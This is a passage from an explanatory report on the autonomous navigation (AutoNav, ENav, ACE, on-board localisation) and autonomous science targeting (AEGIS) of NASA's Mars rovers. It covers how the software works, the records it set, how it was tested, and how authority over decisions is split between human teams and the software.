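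6. **Driving.** The rover drives only the first metre of the path, or makes the first 30 degrees of a turn, and the cycle starts again.

ENav does not check every path because that would take too long. Many paths begin with the same arc, so there are 1,848 different arcs to check. Checking every 25 centimetres means 12 checks per arc, or about 22,000 in total. At 10 to 20 milliseconds each, they would take at least three and a half minutes. The rover covers a metre in 24 seconds, so it would spend most of its time waiting. *MLNav* (2022) points out that the best safe path may be so far down the list that ENav never checks it. The rover loses some time by missing that path but is not in danger.

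If ENav has not chosen the next move by the time the rover finishes the current one, the rover has to stop. JPL's engineers call this "overthinking". In their simulations it happened in about 20 per cent of cycles on difficult terrain, usually because the highest-ranked paths kept failing the check.

Abcouwer and colleagues tried to improve the ranking with a neural network trained on 9,500 simulated height maps to predict where ACE would reject the ground. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on maps not used in training. A 5 per cent error rate would be far too high for a program that decided what was safe, but the network only changed the order of the list. ACE still had to approve a path before the rover could take it, so a wrong prediction could waste time but could not make an unsafe path acceptable.

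### Checking the worst case

ACE sets many of the limits on what ENav may choose. It calculates the worst position the rover could be in on uneven ground, because working out exactly how the six wheels and jointed suspension would settle together would take the computer too long.

ACE draws a box on the map around each wheel, large enough to contain the wheel at any angle the suspension might take. It finds the highest and lowest ground in each box and combines these extremes to calculate the greatest possible tilt, the greatest possible bend in the suspension, and the smallest possible gap between the rover's belly and the ground. ACE rejects the path if any of these is outside its limit, or if the heights within one wheel's box differ too much.

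Sideways tilt is the simplest example. It depends on the heights of the suspension joints on the rover's left and right:

tilt = arcsin((right height − left height) / distance between the joints)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the joints are 1.2 metres apart. Depending on where the wheels touch the ground, the left joint could be 0 to 10 centimetres above a reference level, and the right one 5 to 35 centimetres. The largest possible difference is 35 − 0 = 35 centimetres, which gives a tilt of about 17 degrees. If the limit is 16 degrees, ACE rejects the path, even if the right wheels would miss the rock behind the 35-centimetre figure.

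Otsu and colleagues accept such false alarms because a detour does little harm and nobody can repair a rover on Mars. Even so, ACE is much less restrictive than GESTALT, which treated the rover as a solid disc. ACE considers the wheels and the belly separately, so Perseverance can drive with a rock between its wheels if the belly will clear it.

In simulations with a perfect map of the ground, the rover's actual position always stayed within the limits ACE predicted. On a test rover with real cameras, it did so in 98.74 per cent of samples over 130 metres, because the ground heights measured by the cameras were slightly wrong. Otsu and colleagues then widened the assumed range of heights by 15 millimetres in each direction, which raised the figure to 100 per cent. They compared several margins on the same drives, so this was not an independent test of the 15-millimetre margin. They also tested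 ACE for 42 days on a rover with nearly the same suspension and wheels as Perseverance, on ground as rocky as the landing site. The rover reliably avoided hitting its belly on the ground, although some suspension angles occasionally went outside the predicted range.

ACE's guarantee therefore depends on an accurate height map, and it covers only the shape of the ground. Like the earlier rovers, Perseverance cannot recognise dangerous sand before driving onto it, so planners mark sandy areas as keep-out zones.

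### From first checks to 700 metres

The team spent the first 98 sols checking Perseverance and the small helicopter it had carried to Mars before normal operations began. By sol 210, the rover had driven half its distance autonomously, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars*.

Planners next let the rover continue for several sols without new instructions, which was useful over weekends and holidays. In a three-sol plan that began on sol 350, it drove 510 metres, including 320 on the second sol. Opportunity had held the single-sol record, 219 metres, for nearly 17 years. NASA notes that a three-sol drive is harder than three separate one-sol drives of the same length, because planners don't know in advance where the rover will start on the second and third sols.

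In March 2022, the team began a month of driving toward an ancient river delta. Scientists gave up most of their observations so the rover could drive for as long as possible each sol. On a typical day, planners chose a path for up to the first 30 metres, which they could see well in the latest pictures. Beyond that, they set waypoints no more than about 120 metres apart and left the driving between them to AutoNav.

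They also chose a route that suited the software. The direct route was 2.4 kilometres but crossed a field of sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where they expected many drives of less than 50 metres. They took a 4.8-kilometre route around it, over the kind of ground AutoNav had already handled. The choice worked, and Perseverance drove 5,063 metres in 31 sols. But the results reflect good route planning as well as good software, so they are weak evidence of how AutoNav would have performed on the shorter route.

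Over the last three sols, the rover drove 699.9 metres, which JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) describes as the longest drive without human review. Planners still sent new instructions on each of these sols, but they didn't know exactly where the rover was because data from Mars was arriving too late in the day for them to use.

On sol 407, Perseverance made an ordinary drive of 209 metres. On sol 408, planners repeated the same commands and added more waypoints. The rover had stored the number of the stretch it was on, so it skipped those it had completed and drove another 274 metres. Planners extended the route again on sol 409, when they had seen the results from sol 407 but not from sol 408, so the rover drove the last 217 metres from a starting point nobody on Earth had checked.

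An analyst normally reviews the latest data before each drive and judges whether the rover is fit to continue. On these extended drives, the analyst had to rely on older data. Even after an ordinary drive, people see only some of the pictures the rover took. The rover takes about one pair per metre, and the team usually retrieves every fifth pair.

The analyst stopped the driving only once during the campaign. On sol 390, an unknown bug restarted the rover's software during a drive, and the rover lost some of the information it needed for driving. It did not drive again until sol 395. Like the unexpected restarts on Earth Observing-1, the fault caused a delay but did not endanger the spacecraft.

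In the summer of 2023, Perseverance crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, in six sols of autonomous driving. JPL's Tyler Del Sesto estimated that Curiosity would have taken 12 sols longer. The straight-line route was 520 metres long, but Perseverance drove 759 metres, largely because it had to go around rocks too small to show up in pictures from orbit. In the 2022 campaign, it had driven only about 5 per cent farther than the planned route. The Snowdrift Peak crossing is therefore better evidence of the rover's ability to get around obstacles, although it covered a much shorter distance.

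### Steeper slopes and looser ground

ENav initially could not plan a path over ground that tilted more than 16 degrees. JPL had based this limit on the worst performance of a test version of Curiosity in pure sand dunes. The limit hardly mattered during the first three years, when the rover was mostly on the crater floor. But from March to May 2024, Perseverance was on steeper, rockier ground where AutoNav could not find acceptable paths, and planners had to guide the rover themselves for two months.

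In response, the team formed a group to adapt ENav to difficult terrain. The rover had never been allowed to steer itself on slopes above the existing limit, so AutoNav's record on gentler slopes was little help in deciding how far to raise it. The group relied on simulations with many random variations, which indicated that a higher limit would not make the driving worse overall. Later that year, Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes above 20 degrees with autonomous navigation.

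In September 2024, Perseverance began climbing Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that had looked easy from a distance. The soil was much looser than expected, and many drives stopped because the wheels slipped too much. Planners used settings they called slip tables to raise the slip limit above 50 per cent while leaving AutoNav on. This let the rover continue on poor ground, but people still had to find a better route. They also tried driving across the slope and backward, and eventually took the rover to rockier ground, where the wheels gripped better.

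At another site, Midtoya, Perseverance slipped by more than 94 per cent on slopes of around 20 degrees. The scientists gave up on reaching the bedrock they wanted to study and moved on.

Some changes to ENav required new flight software, which the rover began using in August 2025. JPL could not fully test it in time because engineers had removed wheel motors from the best testbed for durability tests. The project therefore finished testing the changes that were always active and kept the others switched off. Maimone and colleagues report that tests of the new features were still under way months later, partly because the team had lost many of its staff. Installing a feature and authorising it were separate decisions, as they had been with Field D* on the older rovers.

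The longest drive came before this update. On 19 June 2025, sol 1540, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, 403 of them with AutoNav. The drive took about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025), so the average speed was about 94 metres an hour, close to normal. The record depended more on a long working day than on any new authority, since the team started the drive as soon as the motors were warm and continued until the Sun was almost low enough to shine into the cameras.

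Perseverance passed Opportunity's total driving distance on 11 October 2026, reaching 45.22 kilometres and becoming the vehicle that has driven farthest on another world (NASA, 2026, *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*).

### What "90 per cent autonomous" means

JPL's announcement of the mission's durability tests, *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), quotes a researcher as saying that more than 90 per cent of the journey relied on autonomous driving. Maimone and colleagues make the same claim. But their table, which runs to December 2025, gives only 75.28 per cent for the mode in which the rover steers around hazards, and another 23.42 per cent for the mode in which it follows a path sent from Earth.

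Verma and colleagues explain the difference. They count a stretch as autonomous if the rover avoided hazards itself, if it could stop for hazards, or if it built a map of the terrain while following a path from Earth. Their figures for September 2024 divide the driving as follows:

| Mode | Maps the ground ahead | Can stop because of the map | Can steer around hazards | Share of distance | Counted as autonomous |
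|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNav | Yes | Yes | Yes | 75.08% | Yes |
| Guarded | Yes | Yes | No | 0.61% | Yes |
| Directed, with visual odometry and mapping | Yes | No | No | 15.31% | Yes |
| Directed, with visual odometry only | No | No | No | 8.09% | No |
| Directed, with neither | No | No | No | 1.06% | No |

The first three rows add up to 91.0 per cent, so about a sixth of the "autonomous" distance comes from drives in which people chose the path and the map did not affect it. The later table does not divide its 23 percentage points of directed driving in this way, but under the same definition about 14 of them would have to come from drives with mapping.

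collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) describes the figure more accurately when it says that the rover used AutoNav to assess the terrain ahead for more than 90 per cent of its distance. For the authority to choose a path, the right figure is about 75 per cent. That is still an enormous change from Curiosity's roughly 6 per cent.

The directed drives with mapping partly resemble shadow mode, because the rover analyses the terrain but doesn't use the result to steer. But neither Verma and colleagues nor Maimone and colleagues describe the rover as choosing its own path, which engineers could compare with the planners' path. The drives could provide evidence about how well the rover maps the ground, but not about how well it would have steered. The mapping may also have a more practical purpose, which is to have a map ready when AutoNav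 takes over.

Even the 75 per cent figure includes all the distance the rover drove with permission to choose its path, whether or not its choices made a difference. On open ground, AutoNav may drive straight from one waypoint to the next. People set those waypoints on nearly every drive. The exceptions were two demonstrations in December 2025, when AI software on Earth planned the route.

### Losing track on featureless ground

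Perseverance used visual odometry for over 99 per cent of its driving, and by December 2025 the method had worked in 99.83 per cent of attempts. But it can fail where the ground has no distinctive features to track.

In late November 2024, near the top of the crater rim, the rover reached ground where visual odometry failed so often that two drives ended early. It failed 34 times over about 75 metres, which accounts for 42 per cent of all the failures in almost five years of driving. The overall success rate was therefore a poor guide to how the method would perform there, because the failures were concentrated on one kind of ground and nearly all of the record came from other kinds.

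On 3 December, planners turned off the protection that normally stops the rover when visual odometry fails too often, and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose this distance because the rover's design means it should be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The two earlier drives had also shown that the ground was firm. Visual odometry kept failing for the first 26 metres, but it must have succeeded at least once, or the new check would have stopped the rover. After that, the ground had more features and the failures stopped.

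Turning off the protection for one drive was a reasonable risk. When Opportunity got stuck in 2005, it had turned its wheels for 50 metres without checking for slip. Perseverance's planners limited the possible damage to what they believed the rover could recover from, and they had some reason to trust the ground. The protection was also preventing the rover from leaving the area that kept triggering it.

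### Motors for 100 kilometres

JPL had designed Perseverance to drive up to 20 kilometres and had tested its motors for 40. By the end of 2025, the rover had gone farther than that. NASA wanted it to keep working for more than another decade so that it could hand over its rock samples to a future mission. To do so, the rover might have to drive a total of 100 kilometres.

Engineers on Earth tested the same types of motor as Perseverance's over the equivalent of 150 kilometres of driving, and approved them for 100 kilometres. The safety margin fell from twice the planned distance to one and a half times. The tests also showed that the rover was using its brakes much more than engineers had assumed. Brake tests were still under way in December 2025.

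The brakes had already caused trouble in late August 2023, when the steering motors stalled because some of the wheels pushed against mostly buried rocks while turning to a new angle. In several stalls, a brake closed before its motor had slowed enough, which can damage both. Engineers allow each motor only five such events for the whole mission, and one motor had three within 156 sols. The team stopped driving until it had found the cause.

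The brakes were controlled in pairs, so the brake on a stalled motor could not close until the other motor in the pair had stopped, and the stalled motor could spring back in the meantime. Engineers changed nine settings so that the rover would detect the problem earlier and slow the motor gradually. After the climb up Summerland Trail, the steering motors showed high currents on easy ground because changes of this kind had made the software stop tracking their position too soon. Engineers fixed this by adjusting the settings again.

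The stalls also exposed a gap in ENav's safety check, which covers only clearance, tilt and suspension. They occurred when the rover prepared for or finished a turn on the spot, which on average requires about 90 degrees of steering from each corner wheel. ENav prefers paths without such turns, but only because those paths take less time. As with the damage to Curiosity's wheels, a path could be safe that day and still shorten the rover's life. Planners began using fewer turns on the spot, and the team set a long-term goal of changing the software so that it would need fewer too.

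### Correcting its own position

By 2022, the main limit on long autonomous drives was that the rover gradually lost track of its position. Visual odometry measures each step well, but small errors add up, and on a long drive the estimated position can be wrong by more than 35 metres. This makes keep-out zones less reliable, so ENav keeps farther away from each zone as the uncertainty grows.

On sol 385, uncertainty about its position stopped Perseverance during a drive. Planners had marked the rims of two craters as keep-out zones, leaving a narrow corridor between them. After 470 metres, the rover's position estimate was so uncertain that the margins added to the zones blocked the corridor completely. The rover waited until people on Earth compared its pictures with a map and corrected its position. They had expected the stop, and it was safe, but the rover could have driven through the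 corridor.

Since February 2026, Perseverance has been able to make this correction itself. It takes five pairs of pictures and converts them into a view from above. A program then finds where this view best matches a map made from orbit. *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* (Kuthunur, 2026) reports that this takes about two minutes and is accurate to within about 25 centimetres. In tests with pictures from 264 earlier stops, the program found the right place every time.

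The new ability lets the rover decide where it is on the map, which is a different kind of authority from choosing a path. Planners define the keep-out zones on that map, so if the rover accepted a wrong position with high confidence, it could drive into a marked hazard while its own checks showed that it was obeying every limit.

The calculation was harder to trust because of the hardware it runs on, a commercial Snapdragon processor originally installed to communicate with the helicopter. The processor is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main processors, but its memory has no protection against radiation and no automatic error correction. Engineers first noticed a problem when repeated runs with identical data gave positions that differed by less than a millimetre. They tested the memory and found at least 46 unreliable bits in its 2 gigabytes. These bits can change from 1 to 0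 within seconds, especially when the processor is warm.

As safeguards, JPL made the software avoid memory known to be unreliable and run the whole calculation at least twice. At first, the rover was to accept a position only if two runs agreed exactly. The team later relaxed this because a newly faulty bit might cause a tiny, harmless difference. Now the positions normally have to agree within 10 centimetres, and their uncertainty estimates also have to be close.

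The safeguards proved useful on the first full run, on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 metres. The first attempt failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical answers, and the rover updated its position. In another run two weeks later, the first two attempts agreed.

Comparing runs works well against random memory errors, because two such errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong position. It cannot detect a mistake that both runs share, such as an error in the map or a program that matches the pictures to the wrong place. The main evidence against a wrong match is the test on 264 earlier stops, which produced no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, and higher on ground unlike those stops.

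## AEGIS: choosing which rocks to measure on three rovers

When Perseverance finishes a drive with AutoNav, it often stops at a place that nobody on Earth has seen. It may have hours of daylight and power left, but scientists cannot pick a rock to study until pictures reach them, usually in time for the next sol's commands. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), software from JPL, lets the rover pick a rock itself in the meantime. Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance have all used it. JPL let Spirit and Opportunity choose which pictures to send home before it let any rover choose what to measure.

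### Looking for clouds and dust devils

The two rovers used to look for dust devils by standing still and taking a series of pictures of the horizon. They sent every picture to Earth, including the many that showed nothing, and a scientist looked through them all. JPL's new software compared the pictures in each series and flagged those in which something had moved. Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues note in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover* that this was difficult because the changes were often faint and the pictures noisy.

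Fukunaga, Biesiadecki and colleagues (2006) describe this detector and a similar one for clouds as the first autonomous science software on the rovers. Wagstaff (2008) reports in *Smart Robots on Mars* that the dust devil detector found dust devils in 30 per cent of the pictures over 26 sols. Sending only those pictures could use up to 70 per cent less transmission capacity than sending the full series. It would not save the rover any time, because the rover had to stay in place until it had taken every picture.

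Like ASE's image classifiers, the detector searched for something scientists had defined in advance, but it could not point a camera or request another picture. A mistake could only waste some transmission capacity or leave out a good picture.

### How AEGIS finds and ranks rocks

AEGIS began as part of a larger JPL project in the early 2000s. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) summarises tests with a research rover called FIDO, in which one program looked for interesting rocks while CASPER, the planner from Earth Observing-1, checked whether the rover could fit in extra observations. Opportunity could not run CASPER, so people on Earth had to set aside time, power and memory for AEGIS in advance, and these went unused if it found nothing.

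On the rover, AEGIS works as follows:

1. The rover takes a wide picture with its navigation cameras, in a direction that people have chosen.
2. A program called Rockster finds places where the brightness changes sharply and links them into lines. It breaks up the lines where they bend too much, joins pieces whose ends nearly meet, and keeps the shapes that are completely enclosed.
3. AEGIS measures each shape. It calculates the average brightness, several kinds of size, how elongated the shape is, and how ragged its outline is. On the two newer rovers it also works out the distance.
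4. It removes shapes that fall outside limits set by the science team, such as those that are too small or too far away.
5. It scores the remaining shapes and ranks them.
6. It points an instrument at the best one or more. On Opportunity and Curiosity, it aims at the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the outline, which keeps the aim away from the edges.

Rockster responds to brightness, not height, so it can find outcrop (bedrock exposed at the surface) even where it lies flush with the ground. But it cannot identify what an enclosed shape is, so it may outline a small crater, a shadow or the rover's own tracks. Its developers usually ran it in a mode that misses many real rocks but produces fewer false detections, because a rover that will measure only one or two rocks doesn't need to find them all.

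Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, give the formula for the ranking:

score = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measured property, such as size. Each α is +1 if scientists prefer high values of that property and −1 if they prefer low ones. Each β is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the property matters. Opportunity's version could use only two properties at a time, while Curiosity's could use any number.

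Suppose scientists want large, pale rocks and care twice as much about brightness as about size. They set α to +1 for both, and β to 1 for brightness and 0.5 for size. They also exclude anything more than 7 metres away, the usual range of Curiosity's laser, and anything with a size below 0.1. The values below are invented, with brightness and size on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Shape in the picture | Distance | Brightness | Size | Score |
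|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale slab of outcrop | 4.1 m | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.10 |
| Pale patch of soil | 5.0 m | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.90 |
| Dark boulder | 3.2 m | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 |
| Pale pebble | 2.8 m | 0.9 | 0.05 | Removed: too small |
| Pale ledge | 9.0 m | 0.9 | 0.8 | Removed: too far away |

AEGIS measures the slab. If the team has asked for two targets, it also measures the soil, which outranks a real rock because the score includes only brightness and size. If scientists prefer dark rocks, they change α for brightness to −1. The boulder then scores −0.3 + 0.45 = 0.15 and ranks first, because the slab and the soil both have negative scores.

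The team can change these settings before every run. The full set, which the developers call a scene profile, describes the kind of rock the scientists find interesting, and AEGIS looks for whatever fits that description best.

### Extra photographs on Opportunity

JPL first installed AEGIS on Opportunity, which had been on Mars for almost six years. Estlin and Bornstein's team had checked individual functions with 348 small automated tests, and the whole program with 246 pictures that Spirit and Opportunity had taken of many kinds of ground. Because the team also used these pictures to tune the settings that they could not change after the upload, the pictures could help catch accidental changes in the code but could not show how well AEGIS would do on new ground. The team also ran AEGIS on a full copy of the rover in an indoor sandbox, to check that the software would not harm the rover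 if it was interrupted or memory ran short. A review board then approved the upload, which took place in December 2009.

AEGIS had to be loaded into the rover's memory before each use, and it was lost whenever the computer shut down, which happened several times a sol. Its authority therefore expired unless somebody renewed it, as ASE's had during its early runs on Earth Observing-1.

JPL tested the parts of AEGIS over the next few months. On sol 2138 AEGIS found outcrop in a picture, and in March 2010 it ran the whole process for the first time, from picture to follow-up photographs. The team asked for large, dark rocks, and AEGIS chose one near a young crater and photographed it through several colour filters. Tara Estlin, who led the software's development, called AEGIS "a way to get some bonus science" in ZME Science's *NASA Mars rover gets smarter as it ages* (2010).

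Estlin and colleagues list AEGIS's first 16 runs on Mars. In ten of them, all or nearly all of the shapes it reported were rocks, though in two of these a fault during the preceding drive kept the rover from taking the follow-up photographs. In three runs AEGIS chose nothing, twice because the picture showed mainly soil and once because it ran out of time. In the other three it chose something that was not a rock: the rover's tracks, some cables on the rover's deck, and a tiny shape near the horizon.

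All three mistakes happened where there were few or no rocks. AEGIS always picks the highest-ranked shape that passes the filters, so when the choices are poor, the filters matter more than the ranking. The team tightened the settings afterward.

AEGIS was supposed to ignore the part of the picture that showed the rover, but Opportunity's cables stuck out slightly beyond the masked area, so the rover took a useless photograph of itself. The same mistake would have been much more serious on Curiosity, where AEGIS was going to aim a laser.

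### A laser on Curiosity

Curiosity's ChemCam instrument fires a laser at rocks up to 7 metres away. The laser vaporises a little of the surface, and the light from the hot gas reveals which elements the rock contains. Each spot is at most about half a millimetre wide, so the laser must be aimed precisely.

Before AEGIS, the team sometimes used the spare time after a drive for "blind" targeting, in which the rover fired its laser at a fixed angle and measured whatever was there. Raymond Francis, who led AEGIS's deployment on Curiosity, says in JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017) that it hit soil half the time.

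Wagstaff reports that JPL was already planning to put AEGIS on Curiosity before the launch, but the rover landed without it. *Mission Overview and Scientific Contributions from the Mars Science Laboratory Curiosity Rover* includes autonomous targeting among the abilities that emerged later. JPL added AEGIS to the rover's software in October 2015, after tests on Curiosity's twin on Earth confirmed that AEGIS could run alongside the rover's other activities and that its laser and Sun checks worked.

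The scientists could not use AEGIS until May 2016. Before then, it processed pictures on Mars under various conditions and selected targets, and the team gradually gave it more authority to act on its selections. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes the last stage, in which AEGIS could select a target, point ChemCam at it and fire a normal series of laser pulses. The early runs therefore seem to have been close to shadow mode, with AEGIS making choices it could not yet fully act on.

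This stage was short. On sols 1184 and 1187, about two months after the upload, ChemCam was already measuring targets that AEGIS had chosen, according to *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* by Francis, Estlin and colleagues. The team finished the checks in February 2016 and then trained the scientists and operators.

Doubts about the software explain only part of the seven months. The team wanted to study the results of each round of tests before starting the next, but as with Field D* on Opportunity, it also had to fit the tests around the rover's other work, including a long-planned study of sand dunes in January.

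### SuperCam on Perseverance

Perseverance carries SuperCam, a successor to ChemCam that can also analyse a rock's minerals from the infrared light the rock reflects. SuperCam's designers expected it to use AEGIS from the start, and *The SuperCam Instrument Suite on the NASA Mars 2020 Rover* describes the software as an alternative to having the science team choose targets.

Even so, AEGIS did not begin its tests on Perseverance until March 2022, 13 months after landing. At first it chose rocks and had SuperCam photograph them, but did not fire the laser (SpaceWar's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap*). The photographs showed engineers where SuperCam was pointing, and they adjusted several settings between tests. This was a more demanding test than shadow mode because the instrument actually turned toward the rock, omitting only the step that could cause damage. On 18 May, AEGIS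 used the laser on two rocks (NASA's *Perseverance's SuperCam Uses AEGIS For the First Time*, 2022). The operations team started using AEGIS about a week later.

This version, which the team nicknamed AEGIS-Lite, had standard commands and only basic features. An expanded version followed in February 2023 and let people adjust both the choice of rocks and the measurements (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024, *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance*). The update mainly gave people more control over AEGIS, and it did not let AEGIS do anything more dangerous.

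| Rover | Time on Mars before AEGIS | First tests on Mars | In regular use | What the rover did with a chosen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Almost 6 years | From December 2009 | After March 2010 | Photographed it in colour |
| Curiosity | About 3 years | From October 2015 | May 2016 | Measured it with a laser |
| Perseverance | About 1 year | March 2022 | May 2022 | Measured it with a laser and other methods |

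*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) credits AEGIS's success on the first two rovers for the decision to include it in Perseverance's main mission. JPL could reuse some of the tests from Curiosity, which reduced the work, but it still ran new tests on a nearly complete copy of Perseverance and reviewed the first operations on Mars in detail.

### The limits on AEGIS

AEGIS could damage a rover in two main ways. SuperCam's laser can pit titanium, so it must never hit the rover. SuperCam's telescope must also not point near the Sun, which could damage the instrument. This is a danger even when the rover is looking at rocks, because the Sun may be low in the sky.

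Perseverance's ordinary flight software guards against both. It will not fire the laser if the beam would pass through the rover or a safety margain around it, and it will not point SuperCam too near the Sun unless the instrument's focus is in a safe position. These checks apply to every command, including those that people write.

AEGIS also has its own checks, which stop it from choosing an unsafe target. They use the actual positions of the rover's arm and suspension to find out whether the rover is in the way. If the rover has driven or moved its arm since AEGIS picked a target, AEGIS discards that target, because the path to it may no longer be clear.

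If AEGIS made an unsafe choice, the flight software should stop it, and the rover would lose a measurement. According to JPL's project page, the flight software has never had to do this on Perseverance, so AEGIS's own checks have caught every unsafe target that the flight software would have recognised.

Operators also limit how long AEGIS may run. On Opportunity, they could set a maximum duration or a time of day by which it had to finish, so it would not delay a scheduled transmission. On Curiosity, choosing a target takes about four to eight minutes, including taking the picture.

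Most of the decisions about a measurement still belong to people:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to run AEGIS after a drive | Operations and science teams |
| Which way to point the navigation cameras | Operations team |
| What kind of rock to prefer | Scientists |
| Which object in the picture fits best | AEGIS |
| Where on that object to aim | AEGIS |
| How many targets to measure, and how | Operations and science teams |
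| Whether the result justifies a closer look | Scientists |

*Space AI* (2025) calls this pattern "conservative autonomy", because the software makes choices only within bounds that people have approved in advance.

Operators have to make some decisions about AEGIS before they know exactly how the rover will be standing after a drive. After one AutoNav drive, Perseverance stopped on a slope with its cameras pointing west and tilted upward, so the Sun was in the picture. AEGIS found very few targets in the glare and rejected them all because it could not measure their distances reliably, so SuperCam did nothing. For the rest of that series of drives, operators chose directions that would usually keep the cameras from facing west.

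### Correcting a human choice

AEGIS can also help the rover aim at a target that scientists have already chosen. Some of the most interesting features on Mars are mineral veins less than 5 millimetres wide. The rover's mast can be pointed only to within about 2 milliradians, or 2 millimetres per metre of distance. At 5 metres the aim may be off by a centimetre, enough to miss the vein.

In this mode, people point ChemCam at the vein as well as they can. The instrument's camera takes a close-up, AEGIS finds the vein in it, and the rover corrects its aim before firing. This adds about a minute and a half.

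AEGIS has much less authority in this mode than when it chooses a rock. At 5 metres, the close-up shows a circle only 10 centimetres across, so AEGIS can move the aim by a few centimetres at most. People select the feature and can easily see afterward whether the laser hit it. Francis and Estlin report that AEGIS had improved the aim in every such run up to March 2018. But the team had used this mode only twice in the first year, so there were probably few runs to judge by.

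### How good are its choices?

*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis and colleagues, 2017) is the main evaluation and covers the first year of routine use on Curiosity. The team used AEGIS 54 times that year, nearly always to choose a target. Over 2.5 kilometres of ground new to the rover, AEGIS selected the most desired material more than 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 24 per cent expected without it. Every attempt produced a usable measurement. Yirka, in *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (2017), explains that the desired material was outcrop, which is especially useful for working out an area's geological history.

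So the mission's scientists decided what counted as the right kind of target, and AEGIS passed if it found one. The paper's abstract does not identify who judged whether each target was outcrop. AEGIS's developers co-wrote the paper, so this was not an outside assessment. But a geologist can usually recognise outcrop in a close-up picture, which leaves less room for generous marking than judging whether AEGIS chose the most interesting rock.

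The 24 per cent figure is an estimate of what the rover would have hit by firing blind, so it doesn't show how AEGIS compares with a geologist. *AI for Science in Space* argues that a fair comparison with people would have to give them the same pictures and the same time to decide. Somebody could run such a test on Earth by showing geologists the navigation pictures and giving them a few minutes to pick a target. The geologists would probably do at least as well as AEGIS at finding outcrop, and they might notice an odd-looking rock that did not fit the profile.

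However, blind firing is the right comparison for deciding whether to use AEGIS after a drive, because the pictures had not reached Earth in time for a geologist to choose a target.

In JPL's later results, which cover about four years (sols 1343 to 2830), AEGIS selected the preferred material more than 86 per cent of the time. Blind firing would have done so less than 20 per cent of the time. AEGIS's rate was down from 93 per cent, but the blind rate had fallen too, so the preferred material had become harder to find and AEGIS had not necessarily got worse.

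AEGIS also increased the amount of data ChemCam collected. JPL reports that the instrument's average rose from 255 laser shots per sol to 311 after AEGIS came into use, an increase of 22 per cent. Yirka gives a rise from 256 to 327, or 28 per cent. Both figures compare the periods before and after, so some of the increase may come from other changes in the rover's activities. But AEGIS clearly added measurements, because it chose targets during time when the rover could not otherwise have made aimed measurements.

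### Discoveries and everyday use

Some of the rocks that AEGIS picked were unusual. On sol 1612, ChemCam measured the highest concentration of chlorine it had ever found. On sol 1662, it measured a rock unusually rich in phosphorus, manganese and iron. Scientists followed up on both results. On Perseverance, the target from sol 910 contained the first silica-rich material detected in Jezero Crater that had formed in an ancient hydrothermal system, where hot water flowed through the rock.

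AEGIS chose these rocks by their appearance. The laser then measured their composition, and scientists, not AEGIS, noticed that the results were unusual. The discoveries are good evidence for making more measurements, but we can learn little from them about whether AEGIS is good at choosing important rocks. PIXL, another instrument on Perseverance, does use composition to guide its work. While it scans a rock up close, its early readings can determine which spots it examines for longer.

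A quick result can also change the scientists' plans. Roger Wiens, who led the SuperCam team, said in a statement quoted in *Pew pew! Perseverance rover on Mars picks its own prize rocks* that a quick result could alert them to an unusual composition before the rover moved on. In one case, AEGIS's measurements showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the scientists were looking for, so the team drove on without spending time on a sample.

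Perseverance's team came to depend on AEGIS most when the rover was driving far and fast. Over 83 sols in 2024, the rover travelled 2.44 kilometres from Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel. The team sent it 48 plans in that time and included AEGIS in 45 of them. SuperCam's laser measured 112 targets, half chosen by people and half by AEGIS. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS chose every target.

By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance.

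### Cheap mistakes and quick adoption

A poor choice by AEGIS usually uses up a few minutes and some energy. The rover would often have been waiting anyway, and the measurement usually has some value. When Perseverance's AEGIS cannot find a suitable rock, it sometimes picks a pale patch of soil, but the SuperCam team occasionally measures soil on purpose. If the scientists dislike the choice, they can normally select a better rock in the next plan, unless the rover has to leave first.

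AEGIS's mistakes are also easy to see. SuperCam photographs each target before and after the laser fires, so scientists can check every choice within a sol or two. When ASE deleted a cloudy picture, they had nothing left to check. If mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, a team can learn from ordinary use without having to settle every doubt beforehand.

Within a year of AEGIS's release on Curiosity, scientists were using it after almost every drive for which the rover had enough power. Planners seldom used AutoNav on the same rover, although AutoNav had a much longer record on Mars. A bad route can damage the wheels or trap the rover, while a bad target only wastes a few laser shots.

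Rover planners can often choose a good route without AutoNav, whereas AEGIS mostly makes choices that nobody on Earth could make in time, so scientists gave up almost nothing by using it. AEGIS also added little work, since Perseverance's operators generally only have to point the navigation cameras and check a few settings. These advantages may have mattered as much as the minor consequences of its mistakes.

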